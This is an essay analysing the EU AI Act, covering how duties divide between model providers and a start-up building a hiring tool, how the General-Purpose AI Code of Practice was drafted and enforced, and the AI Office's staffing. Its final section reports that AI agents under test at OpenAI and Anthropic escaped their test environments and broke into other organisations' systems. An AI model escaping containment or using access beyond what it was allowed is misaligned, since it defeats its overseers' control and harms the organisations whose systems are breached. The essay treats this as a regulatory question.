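The Act does little about market power. Parliament's negotiators wanted small companies to develop AI without undue pressure from "industry giants controlling the value chain", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. To that end, they promoted regulatory sandboxes and testing in real conditions, which help a small company try out its product but not negotiate with its supplier. The AI Office can supervise systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and the International Bar Association sees this power as a first competition rule for AI. That seems generous, since the provision decides who supervises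 such a company but does not limit what it can charge or whom it can exclude.

In early 2024, Von Thun gave the EU credit for the deal, including its binding rules for foundation models. But in *EU does not need to wait for the AI Act to act* he warned that the Act would take years to have much effect and urged the Commission to use competition law and the Digital Markets Act in the meantime.

### A European start-up on an American model

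Grossi and colleagues also favoured duties on model providers in June 2024, but for the sake of European industry. They expected most European AI systems to run on large models from non-EU companies. Placing the regulatory burden on the developers of those models could therefore shift it out of the EU and help European companies grow.

Folkman, an analyst in the programme that Riekeles headed, took a less favourable view of the Act in an op-ed of October 2024. He accepted the case for firmer competition enforcement and compared investments in AI with Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, which had removed a potential competitor. But he attributed Europe's shortage of large technology companies to scarce venture capital, regulation and a fragmented single market. He wrote that the AI Act puts large administrative burdens on companies with few resources. He didn't say which duties he meant,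 and none applied yet.

An example helps distinguish the duties. A start-up in Lisbon rents access to an American model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to an employer.

| Company | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| American model provider | Documentation for regulators and for the start-up, copyright policy, summary of training data, EU representative, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | August 2025 for new models |
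| Start-up | Risk management, data quality, accuracy, conformity assessment, monitoring after sale | December 2027 |
| Employer | Competent human oversight, logs kept for at least six months, notice to workers and applicants | December 2027 |

The start-up can adapt the model without taking on the American company's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Here, that third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the model has 400 billion parameters and the start-up trains it further on 100 million tokens of CVs and job adverts, the rule of thumb gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸, or 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is one fifty-thousandth of the limit.

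Grossi and colleagues are right that the duties for the model itself fall on the American company, but the start-up has duties of its own. It still has to show that its tool is fit for sale, for instance by submitting the same CV under a man's and a woman's name and comparing the scores. The American company's documents help the start-up understand the results, though trade secrets limit what it can learn about the training data.

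The Act also requires the start-up and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, shows that this can fail when the start-up reaches the model through another company's cloud service or chatbot, because it may have no contract with the model's developer and may not even know who all its suppliers are. He recommends that each company deal with its direct supplier, which would then get the information from its own supplier.

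Schnurr also wants suppliers to be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service. He argues that duties meant for sensitive uses would otherwise spread to ordinary digital services. But if the leading providers all ruled out high-risk uses, the Lisbon start-up would have no model to build on. Microsoft, which sells access to models, was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included his paper.

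An exclusion of this kind already exists for finished AI systems. If the employer used a general chatbot to rank applicants, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which includes the Digital Omnibus changes, requires the chatbot's provider to help by explaining known failures and giving access for testing. That duty does not apply if the chatbot's provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

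Riekeles and von Thun's concern about bargaining power is therefore relevant to the start-up even though the Act has model rules. The start-up has a right to documentation, but no right to buy access or to a fair price. Folkman's complaint applies much more to the start-up's own duties than to the model provider's, which save the start-up work. Because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, most of the start-up's duties do not apply yet, while the American company has had duties since 2025.

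### Costs and European model providers

One objection to Grossi and colleagues is that American providers will pass their costs on to European customers. How far they can do so depends on the type of cost. A provider writes most of its documentation once per model, however many customers it has. If compliance cost €20 million a year and customers spent €10 billion, passing on the full cost would raise prices by 0.2%. Without the documentation, every start-up using the model would have to investigate it for itself.

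Helping individual high-risk customers is different because each new customer adds to the provider's costs. A provider could charge for that help or stop serving such customers. Schnurr warns that suppliers may withhold their products if they find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive. Losing access would hurt the start-up more than paying a slightly higher price.

A second objection is that Europe has its own model providers, and France and Germany resisted the rules because of two of them, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk, which helps Mistral because it has released many of its models openly. But a European company that trains a model above 10²⁵ FLOPs has the same duties as an American one, with less revenue to pay for them. The argument that the burden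 falls on foreign companies therefore weakens as Europe builds more large models.

Grossi and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wanted future rules to consider companies' capacity to comply and their strategic importance to EU competitiveness. Considering capacity is reasonable, since a small company can't staff a compliance department like Google's. But strategic importance is a poor reason for lighter safety duties, because a fault in a European model harms people as much as a fault in a model from elsewhere. The International Bar Association had already warned in April 2024 that the Commission's wide discretion over which models count as systemic would let it conduct industrial policy.

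Lighter rules would not have guaranteed independence either. Folkman called Mistral the only notable European challenger, and by the time he wrote, it had partnered with Microsoft.

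## The Code of Practice and its enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models that negotiators agreed in December 2023 are broad. Article 55, for example, requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or when a risk is too high. Harmonised standards for this could not be ready by 2 August 2025, when the duties began, so the Act provides for a code of practice as a stopgap. Torchio and Goodger's policy brief of September 2025 is about this code.

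### A stopgap for missing standards

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must meet their duties under the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code, while other providers have to convince the AI Office in some other way. The Code gives signatories less security than a harmonised standard would. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

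The Code's three chapters follow the Act's two classes of model. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who led work on the safety chapter said in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed it would concern 5 to 15 companies.

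Thirteen independent experts wrote the text. Torchio and Goodger put the number of participants at nearly 1,000, while the Commission's announcement, reproduced by the trade agency Portugal Global, gives more than 1,000. Zach Meyers recounts in the Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act* that the AI Office first planned a closed process, mostly with model providers, but changed its plan after criticism. A 2012 EU regulation governs how standards bodies work, but Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU law governs how to write a code of practice. The Commission could therefore largely decide whom to consult and when.

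### Four drafts

Torchio and Goodger trace the Code through four versions.

| Draft | Systemic risks | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | One list of six risks | Measures for both upstream and downstream compliance |
| 19 December 2024 | Two tiers, the second called "additional risks for consideration" | First steps towards making providers prove compliance |
| 11 March 2025 | Two tiers, with a weaker name for the second | Significant concessions to providers |
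| 10 July 2025 | No tiers, in their reading | Providers to prove compliance, but only for data from web crawling |

The tiers caused the sharpest dispute. The first tier covered dangers such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and the second covered risks to infrastructure, public security and fundamental rights. Critics objected that this made large-scale discrimination an optional concern, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger agreed with the critics and welcomed the final text, which they read as no longer distinguishing between systemic risks.

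The final Code still treats some risks differently from others. Every provider of a model with systemic risk must analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For anything else, the provider lists possible risks, examines them and decides which are systemic. For example, it must consider whether long conversations with the model damage users' mental health, a concern that Torchio and Goodger raise, but it may conclude that this risk isn't systemic and analyse it no further. Even so, this is stricter than the third draft, which left such risks for "potential consideration".

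The final Code still requires independent evaluators to assess new models with systemic risk. These evaluators get free access to the most capable versions. The Code exempts models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Torchio and Goodger expect this exemption to matter little, because companies want each release to differ from the last. Their reasoning is plausible for a flagship model but less so for a minor update.

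They also report that the final draft dropped whistleblower protection and providers' assessments of whether their own safety measures were adequate. The claim about assessments is wrong, or at least too strong, because Samwald and colleagues require each signatory to assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, at least every 12 months after a model's release.

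### An acceptable compromise

Torchio and Goodger call the final Code "an acceptable compromise" and a first step towards safer general-purpose AI in the EU. They mostly criticise the process that produced it. They cite Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, which found that industry had privileged access to Commission meetings and its own workshops. Experts in the working groups said the Commission lacked transparency from around the third draft. Large foreign companies threatened not to sign, and the US administration tried to influence the discussions.

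In May 2025 a press report alleged that the Commission was considering a pause in the Act's implementation. According to Torchio and Goodger, the Commission had contemplated a pause only if problems arose with the technical standards. The standards were late, and the Digital Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties for general-purpose models.

The two analysts' overall judgement of the process is unclear. They write that the Commission mostly "skilfully managed" it, but also that its concessions to industry led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. The drafts are inconclusive. Providers got weaker language on whistleblowers and some relief on copyright, but they didn't get rid of outside evaluation, which costs them money and exposes their models to outsiders. The removal of the tiers, which the analysts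 welcomed, happened in the same opaque final months.

### Reports before release

The brief's first recommendation is that providers send the AI Office interim Model Reports before they release a model. A Model Report describes a model, its systemic risks and what the provider has done about them. Torchio and Goodger fear that without interim reports, regulators will discover the risks of new capabilities "only when it is too late".

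They describe the existing deadline in their analysis as requiring documents after a model's release, but in their recommendations as requiring full reports at release. The second version is closer to the Code. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, and the law firm BCLP both write that the AI Office receives a report before the model goes on the market. A provider acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it supplies an interim report first.

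Suppose a company releases its first model with systemic risk on Monday 30 November 2026. It must confirm its safety framework, a general description of its procedures, by 16 November and give the AI Office access to it within five business days, so by 23 November. The Model Report, which contains the test results, may arrive on 30 November. The AI Office is then guaranteed a week with the framework before the release, but no time with the results. The worry therefore holds, even though "after the release" misdescribes the normal deadline.

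An earlier report would have drawbacks, because test results change until the last weeks and companies would have to reveal unfinished products. It would also help only if the AI Office had the staff to read it.

In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks along the "entire model lifecycle", including development. A company must define trigger points, such as a certain amount of training computation, and run quick evaluations each time it reaches one. Torchio and Goodger therefore go too far when they write that the Code lacks any safeguards during a model's development. However, the Code gives outsiders no view of this work, since the company conducts the evaluations and keeps the results until the Model Report is due.

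According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. BCLP lists a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Whistleblowers

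The brief's second request is to reinstate whistleblower protection. This complements the first because, if results stay inside the company, employees may be the only people who can warn a regulator.

The final Code weakened this protection. The third draft made it a separate commitment, but the final text only includes it in examples of good practice, in the section on a healthy risk culture. One example is telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and making that policy easy to find, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its index of company practices. Another is not retaliating against workers who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities. The Code does not change the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive.

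The experts behind the safety chapter shared the concern. In their July 2025 statement, they listed whistleblower protection among the legal gaps that other EU measures needed to fill, and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission has since set one up, giving people who work with AI providers a confidential way to report suspected violations. The channel does not stop an employer from dismissing someone who uses it, but it addresses part of the complaint without a change to the Code.

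### Risks, copyright and the rules for writing codes

Torchio and Goodger want the list of systemic risks expanded to include new kinds of harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The Code already names risks to fundamental rights as a type that providers must consider. Torchio and Goodger don't say whether discrimination should be added as an example of that type, which would leave providers to decide whether to analyse it, or join the four risks that every provider must analyse.

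On copyright, they credit the Code with reversing the burden of proof, so that providers would have to show they have the necessary rights, whereas traditionally rightsholders had to prove infringement. A voluntary code can't make that change. A signatory may have to show the AI Office how it respects copyright, but a rightsholder who sues it still has to prove their case under ordinary law.

Their other point about copyright is stronger. The Code's measures apply to web crawling, the automated collection of web pages, including crawled material in datasets that a provider obtains from others. A company that owns a social network can train a model on its users' photographs without crawling anything. Torchio and Goodger therefore want the Code to cover other sources, such as live data streams and connected devices. Copyright law already applies to those sources, so the gap is in the commitments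 signatories make under the Code.

They also ask the Commission to write official guidelines for drafting such codes more transparently and with fairer representation. They argue that the lack of any law on the subject let the Commission become less open halfway through. They saw the next code, on labelling AI-generated content, as a chance to do better. According to Gao, more than 180 organisations were on the first list of its signatories, though this doesn't show that the drafting was more open.

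### The charge that the Code goes too far

Rightsholders and civil society groups found the Code too weak, but others thought its requirements went beyond the Act's. Torchio and Goodger mention the second view and cite an essay by the legal scholar Martin Ebers, but they don't answer it.

During the drafting, Meyers argued at the Centre for European Reform that the Code should translate the Act's requirements into specific measures and add nothing. He feared that, with about a thousand participants and nine months to finish, drafters would include ideas whose consequences nobody had tested or provisions that legislators had never agreed, giving companies less reason to accept the law as legitimate. The official reply, which the law firm Paul Weiss quotes, is that the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

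Outside evaluation is a good test of that reply. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model fail. It does not require outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions internal or independent external testing as alternatives. On this point the Code goes further than the Act's wording. Its defenders can answer that the Act requires state-of-the-art methods, that companies are poor judges of their own products, and that a provider who disagrees need not sign. The last answer is less convincing because the AI Office will probably use the Code to assess all providers, including those that don't sign.

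The recommendation on interim reports would face the same objection. Legislators did not make a model's release depend on official approval. A regulator that read alarming results in an early report would be under pressure to oppose the release, even though sending the report isn't the same as asking for permission.

Most large Western developers signed anyway. Kroet (2025) reported about 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, plus xAI for the safety chapter only. Meta, whose refusal the brief mentions, and the best-known Chinese developers were still not on the list. The Commission was still presenting the July 2025 text. Torchio and Goodger expected a review by 2027.

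### Powers and staff

For its first year, the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million.

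A further regulation has applied since 10 August. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains how the regulation requires providers to give access to a model and how it lets a company defend itself before being fined. The Commission also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

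Torchio and Goodger warned that staffing is the weak point in enforcement. They wanted the AI Office to recruit more staff, especially technical experts, and cited the UK AI Security Institute, with its 250 employees, as an example. They gave no figure for the AI Office, but the leaders of the safety chapter had already asked for 100 people in the office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

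In June 2026 the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. A few days before the new powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The British institute studies and tests models but has no law to enforce, so its 250 employees are best compared with the AI Office's 40 safety staff. The Office has fewer than a sixth as many people for this work, and they also have to support legal proceedings. In September eight think tanks called for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

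The AI Office's small team sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Office gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

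### Agents outside the test environment

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

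On 4 December Bloomberg reported, and Reuters relayed, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies, and nobody has found that either company broke the law.

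It is also uncertain whether the law applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't cover these activities and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports his comments and the reply of an unnamed Commission official, who said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but could do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

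Both sides have some support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, a requirement that would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes planned trials, and an agent that breaks out of a closed test does not fit that description well. Scannell's reading is simpler, but the Commission's is closer to the purpose of the systemic-risk rules.

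The incidents support the brief's concern about unreleased models. They caused harm before any Model Report was due, and the AI Office had to ask for information that the companies had not volunteered. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have met its deadlines under the Code, because it could also have filed a confidential report.

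They give less support to the proposed remedy. Torchio and Goodger had in mind cases where regulators learn of a dangerous capability only after the public has access to it. Here the danger arose during the tests, so a report on the results would have come too late. An interim report would have helped only if it had arrived before the tests and described how the company contained its agents, and if someone at the AI Office had noticed a weakness that the company's engineers had missed.

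The brief does not discuss the research exemption, which limits what any revision of the Code can achieve. By signing the Code, both companies accepted duties that apply during development, but the Commission can fine them only for breaching the Act. If Scannell is right, the Commission cannot enforce those duties until a model is released, and only legislators can change that. The Commission's view would allow it to act once an agent has escaped and affected the EU market, but not while a company is preparing an unsafe test.
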